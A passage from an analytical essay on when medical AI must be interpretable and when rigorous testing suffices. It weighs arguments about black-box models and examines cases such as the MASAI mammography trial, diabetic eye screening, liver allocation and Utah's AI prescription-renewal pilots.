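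Researchers often assume that a drug's effect in a trial will carry over to ordinary practice, but an algorithm can fail at another hospital in the same city, according to a paper that Blackman and Veerapen quote. Its example is a network that, during development, detected diabetic damage to the retina better than eye specialists did. At a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting made many of the photographs unusable. Blackman and Veerapen reply that such failures reflect the quality of the algorithm and its training data, and that doctors can compare their patients with the people in those data. A trial run on local photographs would have revealed the lighting problem in advance, but comparing ages and ethnic groups would not have, and an explanation of the network's outputs probably would not have either.

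Algorithms and the conditions they are used in also change. Véliz and colleagues note that aspirin works the same way every year, while many black boxes are revised as new data arrive. A hospital can prevent this by insisting on a fixed version, but a fixed version can become outdated. In their example, an algorithm learns to suspect severe cancer in people from a district with a toxic factory. Five years later the factory has closed, and the algorithm overestimates the severity of cancers there. Surgeons may remove tumours that would never have caused harm, and the surgery seems successful because the patients survive. Véliz and colleagues think that only randomised trials can expose this overtreatment.

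Few algorithms have been through trials like those for drugs. Babic and colleagues point out that the FDA had usually cleared AI devices without requiring a clinical trial. Lack and colleagues cite a systematic review of studies in which AI supposedly outperformed clinicians, and only a tiny fraction of those studies were designed in a way that could support the claim. Many drugs fail in the last stage of trials after promising early results, and an algorithm tested only on stored records has not reached that stage. London could accept all this, since his argument applies only to carefully tested algorithms, but it means his third premise is false of many products now on sale.

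Besides knowing that lithium works, doctors know its side effects and which patients should avoid it, and they can measure its level in the blood. A diagnostic algorithm does harm by giving a wrong answer, and a missed cancer causes no side effect, such as a rash, that would alert the doctor to the error. Documentation can list the patient groups for which an algorithm performs badly, much like a drug leaflet, but only if someone has tested it on those groups.

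Finally, Véliz and colleagues note that how aspirin works is a natural fact, whereas how algorithms work depends on people. Patients who needed lithium could not choose a version with a known mechanism, but a hospital that needs a risk score can often choose a readable one. The history of lithium therefore supports using a black box when there is no equally good alternative, but it does not justify giving up the search for one.

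London's first premise puts tests ahead of theories, but some philosophers require both. Mattioli and Pelillo describe Federica Russo and Jon Williamson's view that a causal claim needs evidence of both a statistical link and a mechanism that could produce it. On that view, good trial results alone cannot fully establish that a treatment works. This seems too strict for aspirin. It also has little bearing on a network that only detects cancer in a scan, because detection doesn't require a causal claim. It matters more for an algorithm that recommends treatment, because recommending a treatment assumes that it will change the outcome.

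### More accurate, but used worse

Hatherley and colleagues mainly dispute the inference that an accurate algorithm will improve patients' health. An algorithm helps patients only through what people do with its output, and people may use an opaque one badly. They point to algorithm aversion, in which users keep rejecting an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well. Researchers have observed this aversion most often among experts in the field, people who have seen the algorithm make even a small mistake, and users who find the algorithm opaque.

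The invented example below shows how this could reverse the ranking of two models. Doctors use each model on 1,000 patients. When they don't follow a model, they rely on their own judgement, which is right 75% of the time. They cannot tell when the model is wrong.

| | Black box | Interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model alone | 90% | 86% |
| Patients for whom doctors follow it | 500 | 900 |
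| Correct decisions when they follow it | 450 | 774 |
| Correct decisions when they don't | 375 | 75 |
| All correct decisions | 825 | 849 |

The black box is four percentage points more accurate, but it leads to 24 fewer correct decisions when doctors follow it for only 500 patients. If they followed it for 660, the two models would lead to the same number of correct decisions. If they followed it for 900, the black box would lead to 36 more.

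The argument is sound, but it depends on how large the difference in use is. A gap between 50% and 90% is much larger than the experiments with explanations suggest. Most of those experiments added explanations to a model instead of comparing a black box with an inherently interpretable model, so they do not test the claim directly. There may also be other ways to reduce aversion. Babic and colleagues cite growing evidence that people accept an algorithm's predictions more readily if they can interact with it, for example by changing the inputs and seeing how the predictions change.

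Hatherley and colleagues add that accuracy is not always what clinicians want most. In a study they cite, some pathologists expected an AI system only to point out suspicious areas on a slide, which they would then judge themselves. One said it didn't have to be very accurate. That tolerance is reasonable for false alarms, which the pathologist can dismiss, but riskier for missed areas, because the pathologist may look less carefully where nothing is marked.

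Blackman and Veerapen answer with a mathematical argument. Let M be the set of all possible models for a task, E the explainable ones among them, and A(m) the performance of model m. Because E lies inside M,

max A(m) over E ≤ max A(m) over M

The best explainable model can at most equal the best model overall, so requiring explainability can never improve the best possible performance, though it may not reduce it either. Developers have limited data and time, so they find a good model rather than the best possible one. They may do better with a readable model if it lets them spot errors in the data, as Rudin reported from her work on the electricity grid. And if A measures accuracy, the model with the highest A may still be worse for patients, as in the table.

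### Can doctors answer for what they cannot examine?

Several authors in the review worry that black boxes leave doctors responsible for decisions they cannot check. A doctor who disagrees with one cannot examine its reasoning, and might follow it simply to avoid blame.

Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors already take responsibility for using MRI scanners, which many of them could not fully explain. Blackman and Veerapen reject this comparison because the radiologists who interpret the scans understand the physics. They prefer to compare black boxes with clinical guidelines, where about half of the recommendations rest on expert opinion without direct evidence. Doctors weigh a guideline against everything else they know about the patient, and the law judges whether they acted reasonably. Blackman and Veerapen think doctors can treat a black box in the same way.

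A doctor who disagrees with a black box can use the results of past disagreements to decide what to do. Suppose a hospital has recorded 100 cases in which a doctor judged a mole harmless but the algorithm flagged it, and biopsies proved the algorithm right in 30 of them. The next doctor to face such a disagreement has a good reason to order a biopsy, even without knowing how the algorithm reached its result. But few hospitals will have such a record when they first install a system.

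The weak point in Blackman and Veerapen's position is their reliance on the doctor. They find the case against black boxes acting alone compelling, and defend them mainly as one source of advice among several. But they cite evidence that clinicians struggle to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones. If so, a doctor's involvement protects patients less than their argument suggests. Explanations have not reliably fixed this problem, so it is a reason to test models more strictly even when they come with explanations.

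### What does a patient have to understand?

The argument from consent starts from a patient's right to make an informed choice. In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch argue that if AI systems become more accurate and knowledgeable than doctors, doctors will have a professional obligation to follow the systems' verdicts. If the systems are black boxes, a doctor could be obliged to give advice without being able to discuss the reasons for it with the patient.

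The usual reply is that consent has never required patients to understand mechanisms. Before the woman with a suspected clot in her lung agrees to take blood thinners, she needs to know how likely the clot is, how much the drugs would help, how likely they are to cause bleeding, and what the alternatives are, but not which pixels of her scan influenced a network. Blackman and Veerapen add that doctors often treat illnesses whose cause they cannot identify, and make some diagnoses only by ruling out everything else. They cite estimates that up to two thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms.

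This reply is mostly convincing, although a doctor who diagnoses by exclusion can at least say what they ruled out and why. The patient should also know that the advice came partly from a black box and how often it is wrong. Some authors also argue that consent requires knowing the steps by which an AI system reached its output. Lack and colleagues object that nobody has shown that any post hoc explanation consistently reveals those steps. Supplying such an explanation would therefore not satisfy the requirement, and might only make the patient feel informed.

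### Are doctors black boxes too?

People often misjudge their own motives and invent reasons afterwards, and a radiologist may be unable to say exactly why a shadow looks malignant. Defenders of black boxes conclude that critics apply a double standard when they demand more explanation from software than from doctors.

Hatherley and colleagues accept that this is a powerful argument against banning opaque systems. But it does not show that opacity is harmless, so there can still be good reasons to prefer an interpretable system where one exists. Doctors also have some practical advantages over algorithms. A patient can ask a doctor a follow-up question, and a hospital can retrain or dismiss a careless doctor. One doctor's bad habit affects that doctor's patients, whereas the fault in the QRISK2 calculator affected patients at thousands of practices. But an engineer can test an algorithm on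 thousands of cases before anyone uses it on a patient, and nobody tests a doctor that thoroughly. It therefore makes sense to require more test evidence for an algorithm than for a doctor. Whether to require more explanation as well depends on whether the explanation would reveal anything that the tests do not.

Mattioli and Pelillo draw on a distinction between reliance, which rests on past performance, and trust, in which a vulnerable person accepts a risk because of how they expect someone to behave. Patients trust their doctors in this second sense, and Mattioli and Pelillo fear that an opaque system will damage that relationship if doctors cannot justify depending on it. In Lack and colleagues' simpler model, people depend on a tool such as a clock or a calculator because of its design and calibration, without granting it any authority. If a diagnostic algorithm is a tool of this kind,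 reliance may be enough, and trust can stay with the people who chose it, tested it and act on its results.

### Values hidden in a ranking

In 2019 the ethicist Rosalind McDougall raised the problem that an algorithm may rank treatments by something other than what the patient cares about. Better accuracy cannot solve this, because the same accurate predictions can produce different rankings. Suppose treatment A gives an average of 24 more months of life at half of normal quality, and treatment B gives 18 months at 80%. A ranks first by length of life, but B ranks first if the months are multiplied by their quality, which gives 12 for A and 14.4 for B.

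IBM's Watson for Oncology sorted cancer treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* argues that these categories involved value judgements, because chemotherapy regimens may differ in how they trade longevity against comfort. According to the review *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, Watson's agreement with hospital cancer teams ranged from 23.2% to 95.83%. Agreement was generally lower for older patients, for advanced disease and where recommended treatments were hard to get. Differences in values may explain part of this variation, but so may differences in cost, local practice or the quality of the advice.

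Durán and Jongsma reply that the problem comes from a lack of choice, not opacity. They say the system should show several suitable treatments with their risks and side effects, and the doctor should discuss them with the patient. This would help a good deal, and so would a label such as "ranked by expected survival", which requires no insight into the calculation. However, Véliz and colleagues doubt that patient and doctor can always find out which values a recommendation reflects. A developer can easily label a ranking that follows a stated goal, but a network that learns to imitate the choices of specialists at one hospital also learns their attitudes to pain and survival, which nobody may have written down. Even a diagnosis can contain a judgement about what counts as a normal body.

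### What the public prefers

Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, asked two 18-member citizens' juries in the United Kingdom to compare AI systems that differed in accuracy and explainability. A citizens' jury is a group of ordinary people who hear evidence and discuss a policy question before voting. The jurors favoured accuracy for the two medical uses, diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to transplant patients. For recruitment and criminal justice, they valued explainability at least as much as accuracy.

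Surveys have found similar views. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), people said that interpretability was especially important when stakes were high or resources scarce. But when they had to choose between interpretability and accuracy, they preferred accuracy most strongly under those same conditions. Both this result and the jurors' view of kidney transplants are in tension with Babic and colleagues' belief that a fair procedure for rationing treatment can justify a less accurate model.

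These answers depend on how the researchers framed the question. They told participants that more accurate AI is often less explainable, which Rudin disputes for many medical tasks. They also defined accuracy as making correct decisions, which left out the possibility that doctors would misuse the more accurate system. The results are fairly good evidence that people would accept a black box that led to better care, but they cannot show that a particular black box does.

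### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much accuracy a fair procedure is worth. Much of the rest turns on questions that researchers could answer:

- How much accuracy does an interpretable model lose on a given task? If it loses none, London's fourth premise gives no reason to prefer the black box.
- Do patients fare better when clinicians use an interpretable model or a more accurate, well-documented black box? Hatherley and colleagues expect the interpretable model to win in some cases. Testing this requires a trial that compares the two and follows the patients.
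- How often would people who read a model find a dangerous fault that tests had missed? The asthma rule shows that it happens, but a few famous cases do not reveal how common it is.
- How well do test results hold up at other hospitals and in later years? The faster they go out of date, the less a black box resembles a drug and the more its safety depends on repeated local testing.

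## Which medical uses need an interpretable model, and which do not?

Hospitals have to choose models before researchers settle these questions, and the right choice differs from one use to another. These features of a use explain most of the difference:

- Can someone check the output independently, and soon? A biopsy shows within weeks whether a suspicious shadow was cancer, so engineers can count the false alarms. Nobody finds out how a patient would have done on a different drug.
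- Have trials measured what happens to patients? A trial of this kind tests the model together with the people who use it, so its results include misuse as well as wrong outputs.
- How stable are the patients and equipment? Test results go out of date sooner where scanners, treatments or patients change quickly.
- How much time is there? A doctor with a week to decide can look into a doubtful recommendation, but a doctor with two minutes mostly can't.
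- Does the output contain a value judgement? Testing can show that a ranking predicts survival, but not that survival is what the patient wants most.
- Does the clinician know something that the model doesn't? If so, the clinician has to combine the two, which requires knowing what the model used.
- Must someone be able to contest the result? A person refused a liver needs grounds to dispute, and an average accuracy figure provides none.

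A hospital can rely mostly on testing if errors are discovered quickly, good trials exist and conditions are stable. Understanding the model matters more when a decision involves value judgements or outside knowledge, or when someone has a right to contest the result. Even then, an inherently interpretable model is not always necessary, because a clear statement of what the output refers to may be enough.

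### Reading mammograms

The evidence on AI in mammography is unusually good. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomized 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination. In the other group, an AI system assigned each examination to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers.

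The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, which narrowly ruled out an increase of 20% or more, as the researchers had aimed to do. Because the confidence interval includes 1, the trial does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

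Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. In women with extremely dense breasts, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60% without it, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

This is strong evidence that a screening programme can use such a system even if nobody can follow the network's calculation. The results already include the effect of any cases where radiologists deferred to the system too readily or ignored good advice.

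The evidence is weaker for other arrangements. At least one radiologist read every examination, so the trial does not show that the system could safely read any of them alone. The trial had to be large because interval cancers are rare. The rates correspond to about 82 women in one group and 93 in the other. A hospital can't repeat such a trial after every software update, but it can keep counting the cancers that its own screening finds and misses.

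### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina, can cause blindness if it is not treated in time. A system called IDx-DR looks for it in photographs of the eye and gives a result without a doctor reading them. The FDA authorised the system in 2018 after a trial with 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care sites. The trial checked the system's results against expert readings of more detailed images. IDx-DR detected 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others.

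An explanation of the result would be of little use here, because the staff who take the photograph are not trained to interpret it. They need to know whether to refer the patient, take another photograph or book the next screening. An eye specialist examines the patients who are referred, so the clinic soon learns of false alarms. The other patients might not be examined for a year, so the clinic has to rely on earlier tests of the model to know how often it misses disease.

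Those tests need to cover the conditions in which staff take the photographs, as the poorly lit hospital in Thailand showed. Results were better in a later study of Thailand's national screening programme, published in 2022. A Google system detected 91% of sight-threatening cases among 7,651 patients, compared with 85% for retina specialists.

A system that works alone also needs a reliable way to hand over doubtful cases. Bakumenko and colleagues distinguish between uncertainty that comes from the case, such as a borderline patient or noisy data, and uncertainty that comes from training the model on too few similar patients. They argue that a model should not give an answer when it has been trained on too few similar patients. An engineer can test the handover before clinical use by checking whether the error rate on the remaining cases falls as the system hands over more of the uncertain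 ones.

### Treatments, livers and risk scores

Suppose software ranks drug A above drug B for a patient with depression. A randomised trial can show whether patients do better on average when doctors follow the rankings, but not whether a particular ranking was right.

Hatherley and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which describes how a judgement came about, from a justification, which gives reasons to think it is a good one. They point out that a physician who disagrees with a model gains little reason to accept its output from seeing which features influenced it, even if those features look relevant. A doctor choosing a treatment mainly needs a justification, including the goal of the ranking and the evidence for the drug in similar patients. A black box that comes with the relevant trials and a clearly stated goal might provide this, while a readable formula may not.

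The case for an inherently interpretable model is strongest when care is scarce. Moving one patient up the liver waiting list moves others down, so somebody will want to dispute the order. With MELD, a patient's doctor can check the blood tests, recalculate the score and challenge a wrong value. Critics can also challenge the formula itself, as they did because it put women at a disadvantage.

An interpretable allocation score is likely to lose little accuracy, because these scores use tabular data. If a black box predicted deaths much better, the public might still prefer it, as the British citizens' juries did for kidney transplants. A readable formula can also have an unfair target. The people who run an allocation system have to disclose what it predicts and test it by group, or they could repeat the mistake of using the cost of care as a measure of illness.

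Risk scores that doctors combine with their own findings require less interpretability. A doctor has to know whether the model used a blood test, to avoid counting it twice, but not how much weight the test had. A black box can therefore be acceptable if it comes with a clear definition of the outcome, the values it used for the patient and a range that engineers have tested.

### Alarms for patients who are getting worse

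It is harder to decide whether deterioration alarms need an interpretable model, because staff have good reason to question them but little time to do so. The FDA regulates time-critical software as a device because of this lack of time. *Explainability in Deep Learning in Healthcare and Medicine* (Raghupathi, 2026) recommends putting action before explanation in emergencies such as cardiac arrest and leaving detailed analysis until afterwards.

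This is sensible for a cardiac arrest, but many alarms come hours before a crisis, and a nurse can use a very short explanation. If the display shows that a pulse of 180 triggered the alarm, the nurse can check whether the sensor has slipped. Bakumenko and colleagues give the example of a consciousness score that fell over six hours. The nurse can confirm the decline at the bedside without knowing how the model weighted it.

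Testing an alarm is harder than testing a mammography system because successful treatment can make a correct alarm look false. Engineers should therefore measure not only accuracy on old records but also how many alarms each nurse receives per shift, how much warning the alarms give, and what happens when a monitor or laboratory feed fails. The best evidence would come from a trial that compared deaths on wards with and without the alarm.

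### AI prescribing in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which software from Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 medicines. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Patients prove their identity, photograph their medicine and answer questions about side effects, other drugs and changes in their health. The software cannot start a new drug or change a dose.

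Physicians' checks become less strict in stages. A physician reviews the first 250 patients' renewals before the pharmacy receives them, and the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards. Physicians then check only a random sample. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) says the software must prove consistently safe before each reduction in checks.

Other pilots follow the same pattern with different standards. Legion, which renews psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, must agree with physicians on more than 98% of its first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Nolla Health's software has issued new acne prescriptions since October. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that the software needs at least 95% agreement to advance and must not miss any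 "hard stops", which are reasons to refer a patient to a physician instead of prescribing.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives Doctronic's results for its first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

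Giving only the disputed cases a second review can raise the agreement rate but not lower it. At 91%, Doctronic would have missed the thresholds set for both Legion and Nolla, while at 97% it would have met Nolla's. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has since started an independent evaluation. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other.

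Agreement is also a weak test because the physicians judged the information that the software had gathered. If a patient's kidneys are failing and neither the software nor the physician has that information, both may approve the renewal, and the case counts as a success. The Utah office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that the software has a record of the prescriptions a patient has filled, but may not have recent laboratory results, blood pressure readings or notes from a hospital stay. The office accepts that this information matters most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers.

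The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned that patients who keep renewing drugs without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It asked the state to suspend the pilot, but the state refused.

The office replied that ordinary renewals are often no better informed. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already issue emergency refills from their own records. Patients who run out of medicine can also come to harm. This is a reasonable defence of the pilot compared with current practice, but it also shows that current practice can be a low standard.

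The office also argued that the list of medicines already excluded those for which a full medical record would matter most. But the original list evidently included some risky drugs, because the same memorandum proposed removing flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, and requiring current laboratory results for continued renewals of apixaban, a blood thinner.

Relaxing the checks is much easier to justify for acne treatments. Nolla can prescribe only eight drugs, all applied to the skin, and the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Patients can see these effects and stop the treatment. They usually can't feel their kidneys starting to fail, and the first sign of too much blood thinner may be serious bleeding.

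Even for acne, the early checks provide limited evidence that the software is safe. A physician reviews Nolla's prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. If ten of those patients have a hard stop and the software catches all ten, the result cannot rule out a miss rate of about one in four by the usual 95% standard, because software that misses 26% of hard stops would still have about a 5% chance of catching all ten (0.74¹⁰). In the last phase, physicians check at least 10% of prescriptions each month. If they check only 10%, a single dangerous prescription has a 90% chance of going unreviewed.

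Some of the safety rules do not need an opaque model. A doctor can read the rule "Do not renew apixaban without a recent kidney test", and an engineer can test it like any other code, even if generative AI conducts the conversation with the patient. Doctronic must also log every decision point, so an auditor can check which questions the software asked. However, any reasons that a language model wrote down may not be the ones that determined its answer.

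Evidence from the pilot is still limited. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that about three months after the launch, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefit. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports, using data published by the broadcaster KUER, that the AI had completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests by the end of September.

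### Sorting by use

Raghupathi sorts uses more simply, by whether the software takes part in clinical reasoning or performs an operational function. Diagnosis, prognosis and treatment choice require comprehensive explanations. Scheduling, supply management and image preprocessing require only checks on performance. Sepsis warnings and triage fall in between and need brief explanations.

This would stop hospitals from wasting effort on explanations for appointment software, but some of the classifications are questionable. Raghupathi puts cancer detection in mammograms among the uses that need comprehensive explanations, although MASAI shows how much a good trial can establish without them. The operational functions include "resource allocation", which makes sense for rooms and equipment but not for donor livers. Image preprocessing can also affect a diagnosis. A program that smooths away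 tiny bright specks could hide an early tumour, so it needs clinical testing even if nobody needs an explanation of it.

However, a task can require a lot of reasoning from a person and still have answers that are easy to check. Raghupathi acknowledges that the framework needs testing in large studies and randomised trials. The table below instead sorts uses by the features listed earlier.

| Use | Deciding features | What the engineer must be able to verify | What the clinician must be able to understand |
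|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography with a radiologist | Biopsies and later cancers reveal errors, and a large trial exists | Cancers found and missed, by age, breast density and scanner, and again after updates | What the system's score or mark means, and whether the woman resembles those in the tests |
| Eye screening without a doctor | Specialists check referrals, but nobody soon checks the other patients | Missed disease, unusable photographs, and when the system declines to answer | Whether to refer, retake the photograph or book the next screening |
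| Treatment ranking | Nobody sees the result of the other choice, and patients' values differ | Whether patients do better when doctors use it | The goal of the ranking, the evidence and the alternatives |
| Allocation of scarce care | The ranking contains value judgements, and patients may contest it | The target, and errors for each group of patients | The whole calculation, well enough to challenge a wrong input or an unfair rule |
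| Risk score | The doctor has other information about the patient | Local calibration, and the accuracy of the uncertainty range | The outcome predicted, the data used and the range |
| Deterioration alarm | Time is short, and treatment changes the outcome | False alarms, warning time, and behaviour when data are missing | Which recent change triggered it |
| Renewal of long-term drugs | Records may be incomplete, and harm may be silent | Hard stops and later harm, as well as agreement with doctors | Which parts of the record the software did not see |
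| New prescription for acne cream | Side effects are usually visible and reversible | Hard stops, and accuracy across skin tones | Why a case needs a physician, and what the patient reported |

Only the allocation of scarce care clearly requires a model whose whole calculation people can read. For the other uses, a readable model is still better if it is equally accurate, because it gives people another way to find mistakes.

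### When a product outgrows its tests

Deciding by medical use whether a model must be interpretable works only if the product is used only as engineers tested it. The manufacturer may later change the software or offer it for more kinds of patients.

Doctronic shows how this could happen. Its reviewers judged 31% of the software's clinical escalations overly cautious, and one of its founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. If the software was overly cautious in 31% of all the cases it did not recommend for renewal, approving that 31% would raise the share of recommended renewals from 72% to about 81%. The earlier agreement figures would not cover the extra renewals, because the software had previously treated all of those cases as doubtful. The company also hopes to add injectable drugs to its list. Its agreement with Utah bars services outside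 the original proposal, but the director of the state's AI office can amend the proposal in writing.

Software can also be put to a new use without being changed. A hospital short of radiologists might let a mammography system clear the lowest-risk women without a radiologist reading their scans, a use the MASAI trial did not test. The MELD score was first used to predict survival after a shunt operation and later to rank people for transplants. Researchers tested it for the new purpose, but a busy hospital might not test a product it already owns before using it in a new way.

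This is a good reason to prefer a readable model even when testing is strong, because a reader may notice that a rule is unsafe for the new purpose, as researchers did with the asthma rule. But readability is not a complete safeguard, since MELD's treatment of women went uncorrected for about twenty years.

Retesting addresses the problem more directly. A hospital can approve a product only for the use, version and alarm threshold that engineers tested, and require new evidence when any of these changes. Similarly, whenever Doctronic loosens its settings or adds a new class of drug, Utah could require physicians to go back to reviewing each prescription renewal before it is issued.
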